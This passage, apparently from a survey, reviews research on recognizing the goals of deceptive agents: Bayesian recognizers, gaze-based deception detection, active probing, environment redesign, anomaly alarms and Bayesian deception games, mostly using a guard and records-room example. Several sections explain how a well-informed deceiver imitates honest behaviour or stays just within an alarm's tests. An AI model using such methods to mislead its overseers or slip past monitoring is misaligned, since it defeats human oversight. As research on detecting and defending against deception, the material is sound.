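As long as the deceiver imitates an honest visitor to A perfectly, this ratio is 1, and observing a hundred more actions or adding a second camera in the same corridor will not change the odds. But further observations rule out honest visitors to the records room, who would have turned off by now, so the probability of the records room falls from 0.20 to 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17, and stays there. Watching for longer therefore makes the guard slightly less worried, although the evidence about deception has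 not changed.

The result then depends only on the prior. If the prior for honest visitors to A stays at 0.5, the same footage leads to a probability for the records room that settles at about 0.02 when deceivers make up 1% of all visitors, 0.17 at 10%, and 0.33 at 25%.

An observer who underestimates deceivers does even worse. Suppose the guard expects deceivers to be slightly clumsy, so that each step of the honest route is only 95% as probable for a deceiver as for an honest visitor. If a deceiver then takes 12 perfect steps, the guard's odds that the visitor is deceptive fall from 1:5 to about 1:9.

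The argument applies only while the imitation lasts. An honest visitor to the reading room goes in, but a deceiver eventually has to go elsewhere. If walking past the door has a probability of 0.02 for an honest visitor to A and 0.8 for a deceiver, seeing it multiplies the odds of deception by 40, from 1:5 to 8:1. But the 0.02 has to cover every honest visitor who wanted the reading room and then found it full, remembered another errand or missed the door. If they make up 10% of honest visitors to A, the odds rise only to 1.6:1. A visitor who has passed the door is also 10 steps from the records room, so the guard has little time to act on the better evidence.

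Repeated visits may give an observer better priors. A guard who later learns where each visitor ended up can count how many of those who set off towards the reading room went to the records room instead. Cao and colleagues point out that classical recognizers treat each episode separately, and that the versions that tolerate suboptimal behaviour or handle noise do not adapt across repeated encounters with an adversary. The guard's count is useful only if deceivers keep behaving as before.

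### What the rationality measure can detect

Masters and Sardina's rationality measure cannot reliably identify an agent's type. It falls when behaviour is wasteful for every candidate goal, so it stays at 1 as long as a deceiver is taking an optimal route to a decoy.

For the deceiver who walks to the reading room first, the score starts to fall only after the turn and reaches 12/22, or about 0.55, halfway between the two rooms. If an honest visitor circles the lobby for 10 steps before walking the 12 steps to the reading room, the score drops to 0.55 in the lobby and stays there. Both visitors finish with the same score, but the honest one looks irrational from the beginning, while the deceiver looks perfectly rational until the deception is nearly over. A guard who treated a low score as a warning of deception would therefore stop the honest visitor first.

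Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi warn of the reverse confusion, in which an agent that seems irrational may in fact be rational and deceptive. They say that telling the two apart may be very difficult, and that a mistake is particularly serious if the agent turns out to be deceptive. This is their judgement rather than a test result, and they list distinguishing real irrationality from deception as an open research question. They also note that existing methods for dealing with deceptive agents are still largely specific to one domain.

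Their survey also shows why one general test would be hard to define. Random behaviour, for instance, can have a good reason. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, tries random actions to find out which ones work. In many games the best strategy is to choose at random among several moves, because an opponent could exploit any fixed choice. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that randomness is probably a better sign of irrationality in a person than in a learning program. An observer therefore needs a prior over the sorts of agent it might be watching before it can infer much from odd behaviour.

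### Goals and rationality cannot both be read off behaviour

The difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent wants and how rationally it pursues it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with two components, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation and so represents what the agent wants. The planner turns those wants into behaviour. They use "planner" more broadly than goal recognition researchers do, since theirs may be biased, forgetful or perverse. Together, the two components produce a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows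 the whole policy and only has to split it into its two components.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line. Take the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. It is compatible with every possible set of wants, so the behaviour rules none of them out. Three extreme explanations fit any behaviour whatsoever:

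- The agent wants nothing and simply acts this way.
- The agent wants to perform exactly the actions it performs, and does so perfectly.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does the opposite of what it wants.

A visitor who takes the shortest route to the reading room may therefore be a competent person who wants to get there or a perfectly incompetent one who wants to stay away. The second explanation sounds absurd, but the visitor's behaviour alone doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever someone does to help such an agent, some reward function fits the observed behaviour and makes the helper's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

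Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they show that the three extreme explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. They also show that reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. An observer who prefers simple explanations therefore cannot reliably tell a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact opposite.

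A poker hand shows how the same action can serve opposite goals. Alice has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, as if he held that pair, and Alice calls his bet. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand, and be letting him win to flatter him. Her call makes sense under either explanation, so it doesn't reveal which is true. An observer could tell them apart by reading the procedure she follows, to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

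Their result bears on joint inference. They write the probability of a policy, given the agent's goals, as a sum over all possible planners, and note that it is undefined without a prior over planners. Goal recognition researchers supply this prior when they choose a list of agent types and decide how common each one is. A deceptive visitor and an honest one are two planners that turn different goals into the same walk. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related problem: an observer may be unsure of both the goals and the beliefs behind an AI model's action.

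### How far does this result reach?

The part about simplicity is weaker than the rest. The three extreme explanations all contain a description of the whole policy. If the shortest way to describe a person's behaviour is to describe what they want and how they plan, the true explanation could be the shortest, and the extreme ones would be slightly longer because they build on it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable account of human goals and biases is very complex, because it would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But a complex explanation can still be the shortest. They label this part of their argument a conjecture.

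The argument may also rule out too much. We can split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions in equally silly ways, such as an empty beginning followed by a "law" that lists every event, yet physicists use simplicity to choose between theories. Silly splits matter less for prediction, however. Someone who only wants to forecast the visitor's next step can ignore what the visitor wants, but a guard who wants to know the visitor's goal has to choose a split. The reversed explanation is at most a few symbols longer than the true one.

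However, people constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they include views about what counts as reasonable. In practice, we would find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting what we saw would rely on many such assumptions. Computer programs may be able to learn the same assumptions from human writing. That would make the assumptions easier to supply, but they would still not come from the behaviour being explained.

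The theorem's practical consequences for a guard are milder than they first appear. The designer of a recognizer with two rooms and three agent types is right to leave out a visitor who is trying to avoid the reading room but gets every step wrong and so heads straight for it. Common sense does not justify leaving out the deceiver, though, because people do take misleading routes. Estimating how often they do so requires evidence other than the route the guard is watching. An irrational agent's goals can even be easier to infer than a rational agent's if the recognizer has a correct model of the irrationality, according to work by Chan and colleagues that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite.

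### Can the agent's eyes give it away?

A signal other than the route could help distinguish an honest visitor from a deceiver who imitates one perfectly. Suppose 60% of deceivers glance towards the records room but only 15% of honest visitors do, whichever room they want. In the worked case, seeing that glance would raise the probability that the visitor wants the records room from 0.20 to 0.46. The signal helps only if deceivers cannot control it as well as they control their route.

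Le and colleagues tested this with eye trackers in 2021. An ordinary gaze-based recognizer gives each goal a score that depends on how often and how long a person looks at it, then combines the score with the probability of the person's actions. Le and colleagues added a correction called the honesty degree. For a goal that a player has looked at for t milliseconds, it is

1 / (1 + exp(0.05 · (t − 350)))

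The average fixation, a period in which the eyes rest on one point, lasts about 300 milliseconds, and the recognizer treats much longer ones as suspicious. A goal's honesty degree is 0.92 for a fixation of 300 milliseconds, 0.5 for 350 and 0.08 for 400. The recognizer multiplies each goal's probability by its honesty degree, so a goal that the player stares at loses probability. It also transfers some of the looking time from a suspicious goal to other goals in the player's field of view, since a deceptive player may be watching the real goal out of the corner of an eye.

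In the first study, 30 people moved a vehicle across grid maps with three to six possible destinations. Each person played ten maps in three rounds. In the first round, they simply went to the goal. In the second, they tried to mislead an observer with their route but did not know that anyone would use their gaze to infer the goal. In the third, they knew this and tried to mislead with both their route and their gaze.

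The second study used recordings of 40 people playing Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim railway routes between cities and can block one another. Some players did not know that their opponent could see where they were looking, while others knew and tried to exploit it.

The table gives the average probability each recognizer assigned to the real goal. "Adjusted for irrationality" means the recognizer uses the rationality measure to lower its confidence.

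| Recognizer | Navigation: honest | Navigation: deceptive route | Navigation: deceptive route and gaze | Ticket to Ride: natural gaze | Ticket to Ride: deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Actions, adjusted for irrationality | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Actions and gaze, assuming honest gaze | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
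| Actions and gaze, adjusted for deceptive gaze | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Adjusting for irrationality did not help when players took deceptive routes. The real goal got a probability of 0.34 with the adjustment and 0.35 without it, both barely better than the 0.33 from guessing at random on a map with three goals. For honest players, the adjustment lowered the real goal's probability from 0.62 to 0.57. Le and colleagues explain that the rationality measure flattens the probabilities but cannot raise that of the real goal.

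In the navigation game, when players deceived only with their route, adding their natural gaze raised the average probability assigned to the real goal from 0.35 to 0.38. Once players started to use their eyes deceptively too, a recognizer that treated their gaze as natural averaged 0.30, compared with 0.40 for one that used actions alone. Correcting for deceptive gaze raised the average to 0.41, which was not significantly better than using actions alone.

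Gaze was more useful early in the navigation game. In the first fifth, gaze-based recognizers did better than the actions-only recognizer in all three rounds, perhaps because players still had to find the goal on the map. Le and colleagues report that their corrected recognizer also settled on the real goal earlier than the actions-only one in every round, although the difference was just short of statistical significance in the round with deceptive gaze.

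The results for Ticket to Ride were much better. With deceptive players, the corrected recognizer gave the real goal 0.59, compared with 0.45 for the one that treated their gaze as honest and 0.12 for the one that used only their actions. Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to memory. In the navigation game, the goal was a single coloured square, which players could remember after one look. In Ticket to Ride, they had to keep track of several routes across a large map and could not avoid looking at the ones they wanted. This suggests that gaze is hardest to fake when the task forces people to look at their real goal, which it would not do for a visitor who already knows the way to the records room.

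### What the honesty degree detects

Le and colleagues also used a version of the honesty degree to measure how deceptive a player was overall. It considers how far the player's gaze is from the vehicle, because people normally watch what they are moving. After the first two seconds, a gaze more than 150 pixels away (about 4 centimetres on their screen) counts as a sign of deception.

This measure fell below 0.5, the threshold for suspicion, when players used their eyes deceptively. It did not fall comparably when they deceived only with their route, and the average distance between their gaze and the vehicle was almost the same as for honest players. The measure therefore detects deceptive gaze but misses players who take a misleading route while watching the vehicle normally.

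The formula for individual goals has another problem. Its threshold of 350 milliseconds is based on the length of one fixation, but Le and colleagues define t as the total length of all the player's fixations on a goal. Taken literally, two ordinary glances of 300 milliseconds at one's own destination would give an honesty degree of almost zero. They may have used averages in practice. If they did not, the mismatch could help explain why their corrected recognizer did so badly on honest players in the navigation game when it used gaze alone. It gave the real goal 0.43, compared with 0.62 from the uncorrected version.

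The comparison is also less certain because everyone played the round with deceptive gaze last, when they had the most practice, and because half of the maps differed between rounds. The probability of the real goal, inferred from actions alone, was higher in that round (0.40) than in the one before it (0.35). Players may have chosen less deceptive routes because they were busy controlling their eyes, or the maps may have been easier to read.

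Long or averted looks can also have more than one explanation. Le and colleagues mention that people often take a lack of eye contact as a sign of lying, although it can reflect low confidence or cultural norms. They also mention a study that found more deliberate eye contact among liars than among honest people. A visitor may stare at the records room door because they intend to go in or because it has an interesting sign. To use gaze in joint inference, an observer would need to know how often each type of visitor behaves this way. Le and colleagues' results do not provide those probabilities, because they report average honesty degrees for groups of players but not how many individual players the measure would have misclassified.

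## What should an observer do when it cannot tell?

A guard can often choose well without knowing whether a visitor is honest, lost or deceptive. The choice depends on how likely the visitor is to reach the records room, how much harm that would do and how much trouble it would be to prevent.

In the worked case of a visitor on an optimal path to the reading room, a recognizer that assumed honesty gave the records room a probability of 0.05, and one that allowed for deception gave it 0.20. Suppose the guard loses 100 if the visitor gets into the records room, and can prevent this with a check that carries a loss of 10. At a probability of 0.05, letting the visitor pass has an expected loss of 5, so the guard should not check. At 0.20, the expected loss is 20, so the guard should check. If 0.20 is right, a guard who assumes honesty loses an extra 10 on average each time a visitor takes this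 path.

The 0.20 covers both deceivers and honest visitors to the records room. The guard does not have to separate the two, because the check stops both. In general, a check that costs c and prevents a loss of L with probability q is worth making when the probability of the restricted goal is above

c / (q · L)

Here the threshold is 0.1. If visitors could talk their way past the check 60% of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.25, and the guard would do better on average to let the visitor pass, even at a probability of 0.20.

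The guard does not need an exact prior either. Once the honest visitors to the records room have turned off, its probability stays above 0.1 as long as deceivers make up more than about 5.6% of all visitors. A guard unsure whether the share is 10% or 25% still knows that checking is better.

### Expected loss, worst-case loss and regret

Instead of minimising expected loss, an observer can use the worst-case rule and choose the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. It can also use the regret rule, working out how much worse, at most, each action could turn out than the best action in hindsight, and choosing the action with the smallest gap.

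| | Check | Do not check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the visitor wants the reading room | 10 | 0 |
| Loss if the visitor wants the records room | 10 | 100 |
| Expected loss at 0.05 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected loss at 0.20 | 10 | 20 |
| Worst-case loss | 10 | 100 |
| Largest regret | 10 | 90 |

Under both the worst-case and regret rules, the observer should check here, whatever the probabilities. The two rules give different answers if checking causes a larger loss. Suppose it means closing a floor, a loss of 60. Under the worst-case rule, the observer should still check, because 60 is less than the loss of 100 from missing an intruder. Under the regret rule, it should not, because an unnecessary check loses 60, while missing an intruder loses only 40 more than checking would. Under the expected-loss rule, it should check only if the probability that the intruder is heading for the records room is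 above 0.6. In a choice this simple, the worst-case rule gives the same answer as the expected-loss rule with that probability set to one, and the regret rule gives the same answer as with it set to one half.

Minimizing expected loss is the natural rule when the guard has reasonable priors and sees many similar visitors, so that good and bad luck average out. But the rule can lead to bad choices when the priors are wrong. The guard who assumed honesty applied it correctly and still made the wrong choice.

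The worst-case rule makes sense when the opponent gains whatever the guard loses and can adapt to the guard's habits, or when a single loss would be ruinous. It is wasteful when applied to ordinary visitors. If one visitor in a million wanted the records room, a guard following the rule would still spend 10,000 checking a thousand visitors to prevent an expected loss of 0.1.

The regret rule suits a guard who has no credible probabilities and no reason to think the visitor is an enemy. But it ignores any evidence about probabilities, and adding a third option can reverse its choice between the first two.

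A guard who knows roughly how common deceivers are can base the decision on the highest plausible share. If the share is somewhere between 1% and 25%, letting the visitor pass has an expected loss between 2 and 33. Because 33 is more than the loss from a check, a cautious guard checks. If past records show that the share never exceeds 5%, the expected loss is at most about 9, and the guard can let the visitor pass. This method assumes the worst only about the share of deceivers, which the guard does not know exactly. That seems more sensible than assuming the worst about every visitor's intentions.

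### Leaving the question open

A recognizer could also decline to name a goal. Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in *Active Goal Recognition*, used Ramírez and Geffner's stricter 2009 method, which can return several goals. In one test, they cut off the observations at a random point where more than one goal remained, and an observer that only waited never narrowed the list.

If the observer reports that it cannot tell and no one acts on that report, the visitor keeps walking, just as they would if someone had decided not to check.

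Abstaining helps most against an agent that hides its goal through ambiguity, because the recognizer assigns several goals similar probabilities. It helps much less against an agent that follows the best route to a decoy, because the decoy then gets a much higher probability than the other goals, which leaves no reason to abstain. The 2009 method, which keeps only goals with an optimal plan that fits the observations, may even drop the real goal.

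Passing the case to a person helps only if the person knows something that the recognizer does not. Suppose consulting a colleague adds 2 to the loss, the probability that a visitor is heading for the records room is 0.20, and the guard checks only the visitors whom the colleague flags. A colleague who knows most of the regular visitors might flag 90% of those heading for the records room and 20% of the others. The expected loss is then 7.4, compared with 10 for checking everyone. If the colleague sees only the route and guesses at random, the expected loss is 17. The second case is plausible, because people in the study by Liu and colleagues judged the early part of a route badly even when forewarned.

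### Probing the agent

In active goal recognition, the observer acts to get better evidence. Amato and Baisero (2019) point out in *Active Goal Recognition* that the observer may have to move a camera or take time away from another task to do this. They therefore plan its information gathering and its other work together.

Shvo and McIlraith's observer plans its own tests. In their example, the police are looking for a fugitive who will leave a city by plane, train or bus. They have a drone, but only enough officers to block one route. The method works out the landmarks of each goal and looks for one shared by as few goals as possible. The library is a landmark for the airport but not for the stations, so a planner finds a way to check it, in this case by sending the drone. If the drone sees the fugitive there, the police rule out the train and the bus and block the road to the airport.

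Shvo and McIlraith compared this active observer with a passive one on 15 problems in each of seven domains, and measured how much of the plan remained when the recognizer settled on the right goal. The active observer did better in every domain, with an average of about 68% of the plan remaining, compared with 55% for the passive one. In the domain where an attacker breaks into servers, the figures were 79.4% and 66.3%. These figures do not count the time needed to carry out a test, so they overstate the advantage if the drone is slow.

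Every agent in the tests followed an optimal plan. A fugitive who wants to catch the train could instead go past the library on purpose, and the drone's sighting would then appear to confirm the decoy goal. The police would block the wrong road sooner than if they had not looked.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* adds a way to learn from observations that don't detect the agent. Suppose the agent has two possible goals and the observer can place one sensor. A spot on the way to only one goal is a good choice, because detecting nothing there is evidence for the other goal. The spot the agent is most likely to cross may be useless, because it lies on the way to both. The method keeps a probability for every combination of goal and location, and updates all of them after each observation, whether or not it detects the agent.

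The observer in these tests moved around a grid with a limited field of view, and the agent had private costs that made its route look inefficient. On small grids where the agent started nearby, an observer that used this update and moved towards the agent's most likely location identified the goal in 82% of tasks. An observer that moved at random and ignored the times it did not see the agent identified the goal in 24%. On large grids where the agent started far away, the figures were 60% and 12%.

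The method assumes that the agent is unaware of the observer, as it might be of a high-altitude drone. An agent that knew where the sensor was could walk around it, and the observer would then treat the lack of a detection as evidence against the agent's real goal. The more general version of the observer has a similar problem because it favours actions expected to raise the sum of the squared goal probabilities, which is 0.5 when two goals are equally likely and 0.82 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The sum rises with confidence in either goal, so a deceiver can raise it by making the wrong goal look likely.

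A probe helps against a possible deceiver only if honest and deceptive visitors respond to it differently. Suppose the guard offers to walk the visitor to the reading room, and 90% of visitors who want that room accept, compared with 30% of those who want the records room. The probability that the visitor wants the records room starts at 0.20. It falls to about 0.08 if the visitor accepts, so the guard lets them go, and rises to about 0.64 if the visitor declines, so the guard checks. The expected loss is then 8.2, so the offer is worth making if it adds less than 1.8 to the loss. But if everyone bound for the records room learns to accept and slip out later, and the guard still lets go anyone who accepts, the expected loss rises to 20.8, which is worse than checking everyone and slightly worse than doing nothing.

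Probes can also do damage. When Shvo and McIlraith let their planner use any available action, it sometimes eliminated goals by making them impossible. The actions included changing locks and stealing keys in one domain, and shutting down servers and deleting files in another. To prevent this, they removed every observer action that could affect a landmark. This protects the agent but rules out useful tests, such as blocking one path to see where the agent turns.

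### Redesigning the environment

The guard's employer can also change the building before anyone arrives. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced this problem and a measure called worst-case distinctiveness. In the paper's example, airport passengers enter a hall and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. They can walk 4 steps straight ahead before they have to turn. A single barrier near the entrance makes them turn at once, which reduces the measure from 4 to 0. Keren and colleagues accept only changes that do not lengthen the shortest route to any goal.

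The 2014 method assumes that every agent takes a shortest route. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), Keren, Gal and Karpas instead give each agent a budget of extra steps. An agent may follow any plan for its goal that exceeds the shortest one by no more than this budget. In a version of the airport example, the barrier helps only if the budget is less than 2. Keren and colleagues also prove that a larger budget never makes goals recognizable earlier.

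They treat deception as a special case, in which only the agents heading for one sensitive goal have a budget, and they spend it on following an optimal path to some other goal. In the building, a visitor who wants the records room but continues towards the reading room after the 7 shared steps pays 2 extra steps for each further step, one out and one back. With a budget of b, the visitor can look like an honest visitor to the reading room for

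7 + b/2

steps, up to the full 12. Now suppose the owner separates the two routes at the main door without making either longer. The shared 7 steps disappear, leaving b/2. With 4 spare steps, the visitor's cover lasts 2 steps instead of 9.

This defence does not require the guard to know who is deceptive. It makes deception take more steps for everyone who tries it, but a visitor willing to take those steps can still mislead the guard. The designer also has to guess how many extra steps a deceiver will take. If the guess is too low, the guard will treat a goal as settled while the deceiver still has steps to spare. A deadline could help more than another wall because it directly limits the extra steps a deceiver can take, as it did in the Manhattan case study by Savas and colleagues.

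Other researchers have varied the limit on wasteful behaviour. Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, allow a fixed number of suboptimal actions in settings where actions have uncertain results. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) notes that adjusting a similar bound could help prevent deception. Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021), in *Active Goal Recognition Design*, let the observer change the environment while the agent is moving.

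In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) replaced the budget with a model of how people move. They recorded 200 people navigating 6 × 6 grids and trained a neural network on most of the data. The network predicted 84% of the moves made by people left out of the training data, compared with 71% for a model that assumed shortest paths. They then used the network to redesign 30 grids by blocking and unblocking cells, and tested them with another 200 people. People with different goals shared fewer actions on these grids than on the original ones or on grids redesigned for optimal agents, and a Bayesian recognizer inferred their goals more accurately.

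This is good evidence that a designer should not assume that honest people act optimally. We can infer little about deceivers from it, since the participants had no reason to hide their goals. Kasumba and colleagues also assume that people's behaviour stays the same, which is doubtful for someone who has noticed that the building has changed.

### Noticing that no model fits

All these options depend on a list of agent types or a limit on detours. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) examines what an observer can do when it cannot represent the deceiver's type. The paper proposes ℵ-IPOMDP, which adds an alarm and a defensive policy to a standard model of agents that hold beliefs about one another.

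The deceiver's advantage comes from its depth of mentalising, the number of levels at which an agent reasons about other minds. A level −1 agent reacts to events without modelling anyone. A level 0 agent models others as level −1, and a level 1 agent models others as level 0. Each agent can predict someone one level below it but has no correct model of someone above it. Recognizers that assume honesty are in a similar position, because they model the agent as pursuing a goal without thinking about the recognizer.

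Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. They split the money as proposed if the receiver accepts, but both get nothing if the receiver refuses.

The level-0 receiver knows of two kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other seeks profit, so it starts with an offer close to zero and raises it after a refusal, until it reaches a limit. The receiver's best response to a profit-seeking sender is to refuse low offers until they improve. It gains nothing by refusing a random sender, so it should accept whatever that sender offers.

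A level 1 sender can work this out. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a profit-seeking sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low ones still seem consistent with randomness, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects, depending on the sender's limit. Bayesian updating does not protect the receiver, because the sender anticipates that updating when it chooses its offers.

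### The alarm and the defensive policy

The receiver can notice that something is wrong even though it cannot work out what the sender is doing. After each round, ℵ-IPOMDP applies two tests to every type of sender on the receiver's list.

The first test checks whether the offers are typical of that type. The receiver simulates many sequences of offers that such a sender might make and compresses each one with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. The real sequence fails if it compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones. A sender who pretends to be random but keeps offering a tenth will eventually fail, even though a random sender could make any one of those offers. For types whose actions do not depend on what happened before, a simpler version compares how often each action occurs with its expected frequency.

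The second test compares the receiver's total winnings with the totals in the simulations. A deceiver must eventually fail this test, because the purpose of the deception is to take more than the receiver expects.

The receiver permanently removes from its list any type that fails either test. When no type remains, the receiver stops using its beliefs about the sender and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a "grim trigger", which means refusing every offer for the rest of the game. The sender can foresee this, so it has a reason to be less greedy. In the simulations, senders still pretended to be random, but they varied their offers and gave away more. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

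In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, Alon and colleagues instead have the player switch to the worst-case rule. One player knows which of two payoff tables applies and misleads the other about it, but a level 2 opponent detects the deception and wins 2 points a round from the deceiver. With the alarm, the deceiver notices that its opponent's moves fit no type it knows and switches to its safest policy, which is to play honestly. Both players then score zero. Alon and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule would be irrational in the ultimatum game, because it does not account for what the two players could gain from a deal.

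An alarm can help a guard without identifying the visitor's goal. If a visitor walks up to the reading room and then past it, the path fits neither an honest trip to that room nor an honest trip to the records room. The rationality measure responds to the same kind of mismatch, but it only lowers the recognizer's confidence, while the alarm changes what the observer does. The alarm can come late, though, because a perfect imitation of an honest trip does not trigger it until the imitation ends. In the ultimatum game, the alarm has 12 rounds to accumulate evidence, and the losses in each round are small.

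### Where the alarm fails

Alon and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the alarm works. The deceiver can therefore simulate the tests, take as much as they allow and save its greediest offers for the end, when setting off the alarm no longer matters. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The alarm limits how much a well-informed deceiver can take but does not expose the deception. A deceiver that knows less might take too much and set off the alarm early.

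Strict settings limit a deceiver's options but also reject senders who really are random. One published setting accepts only winnings between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. Taken literally, a truly random sender would fall outside that range about 60% of the time in any given round, and a single failure is permanent. Alon and colleagues found that strict settings sharply reduced the receiver's winnings from random senders, who cannot respond to a threat. No combination of settings was best against every kind of sender.

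The threat reduces the receiver's own winnings even when it works. Suppose the sender wins 9 units and the receiver 3 without the alarm, and 1.5 and 1 with it. The ratio halves, but the receiver loses two thirds of its winnings. Similarly, in the simulations, some settings cut the receiver's winnings from a deceiver by more than half. Once the tests became strict, the sender with the higher limit often refused to make acceptable offers. A fairer split is therefore a poor measure of success for an observer that cares about its own losses.

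A threat also deters only those who know about it and believe it. The simulated deceiver can predict the receiver's reaction exactly, but an intruder may not know that walking past the reading room will make the guard lock down the building. The guard then suffers the disruption of a lockdown without having deterred anyone, and suffers the same disruption if the visitor was only lost. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no alarm with a degree of confidence, and giving a warning first where the two sides can communicate. For example, the guard could first ask the visitor where they are going.

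## Does treating recognition as a game solve the problem?

A deceiver can plan around any fixed rule for interpreting behaviour, even if the recognizer's list includes a deceptive type. In the earlier joint inference example, a deceptive visitor to the records room took the path to the reading room with probability 0.9. If the guard starts checking everyone on that path, deceivers have a reason to avoid it, and the 0.9 is no longer correct.

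Game theory addresses deception by working out the observer's and the agent's behaviour together. It can give the observer a strategy that works even when the agent knows it. But the strategy gives up much of the information that an honest agent's behaviour would reveal, and it requires facts about the agent that the observer may not have.

### A guarding game with one move

Suppose an attacker wants either goal A or goal B, with equal probability, and only the attacker knows which. The attacker first moves towards one of the goals. The guard sees this move and then chooses one goal to guard. The attacker receives 1 if the goal it wants is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded, minus 0.2 if its first move was misleading.

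If the guard trusts the first move and guards the apparent goal, every attacker should mislead. Each then gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the guard is always at the wrong goal. Always guarding the other goal is no better, because attackers can then walk straight to the one they want.

The guard does better by being unpredictable. Let q be the probability of guarding the apparent goal. An honest first move gains the attacker 1 − q on average, and a misleading one gains q − 0.2. The two are equally good when

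1 − q = q − 0.2

which gives q = 0.6. The attacker then gains 0.4 either way. If q were any higher, every attacker would mislead, and if it were any lower, none would.

The guard has a reason to randomise only if both goals are equally likely after the first move, which happens when attackers mislead half the time. The move then carries no information, since goal A has a probability of 0.5 both before and after it. The real goal is unguarded half the time, just as if the guard had tossed a coin. But if the guard actually tossed a coin, attackers would have no reason to mislead, and the first move would become informative again.

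This is a Bayesian game, in which at least one player has private information (here, the attacker's goal) and the others assign probabilities to it. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs. At each point in the game, each player's strategy must be a best response to the other's, given the beliefs at that point. The beliefs must follow from applying Bayes' rule to the strategies the players actually use. Solving for the equilibrium therefore also gives the probability that a deceiver takes a given path, which the designer has to supply in joint inference.

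If a misleading move lowers the attacker's payoff by c, where c is less than 1, the guard should trust the first move with probability (1 + c) / 2. Raising c from 0.2 to 0.6 raises this probability from 0.6 to 0.8 and halves the attacker's gain, from 0.4 to 0.2. But attackers still mislead half the time and reach an unguarded goal half the time. Longer detours therefore make attacks less attractive, but they don't make goals easier to recognize until the penalty for misleading equals the value of the goal.

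Unequal priors change the solution. If 70% of attackers want A and 30% want B, there is an equilibrium in which every attacker moves towards A first and the guard always responds by guarding A, so those who want B get through. If an attacker unexpectedly moves towards B first, the guard still guards A 80% of the time, so no attacker gains by changing their first move.

### Adding protection as the attacker moves

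Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, extended this idea to whole routes. An attacker crosses a map towards one of two goals. After each move, the defender adds protection to one goal, in proportion to the length of the move, and cannot transfer it later. The attacker tries to minimise the protection at its real goal, and the defender tries to maximise it. If the defender knew the real goal, the total protection there would equal the attacker's starting distance from it.

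The defender's equilibrium strategy depends on the goal with the higher prior. After each move, the defender protects that goal with probability

new progress towards the goal / length of the move

and otherwise protects the other one. New progress is the amount by which the attacker has beaten its previous closest approach. Added up over a whole trip to the likelier goal, it equals the starting distance, however much the attacker wanders. An attacker with that goal therefore cannot reduce the expected protection there below what a fully informed defender would provide.

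In the building, the routes to the two rooms are each 12 steps long and share the first 7. Suppose the priors are equal and the guard treats the records room as the more likely goal. The guard adds 7 units of protection to it while the visitor walks down the shared corridor. A visitor who then goes to the records room faces 12 units there, and one who goes to the reading room faces 5. The average is 8.5, compared with 12 for a guard who knew the goal. A visitor who wants the records room does worse by going to the reading room first, because the guard then has 10 more steps to protect the records room while the visitor walks back, for a total of 17 units.

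The attacker's equilibrium strategy keeps the defender uncertain. An attacker with the less likely goal follows the best path against the defender's rule. An attacker with the more likely goal starts on the same path and branches off at one of two points, chosen at random. In one test on a 10 × 10 grid, the goals had prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and two thirds of attackers with the more likely goal stayed on the path past the first branch. They made up 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 of all attackers, the same share as those with the other goal. The defender therefore considered both goals equally likely for any attacker still on the path at that point.

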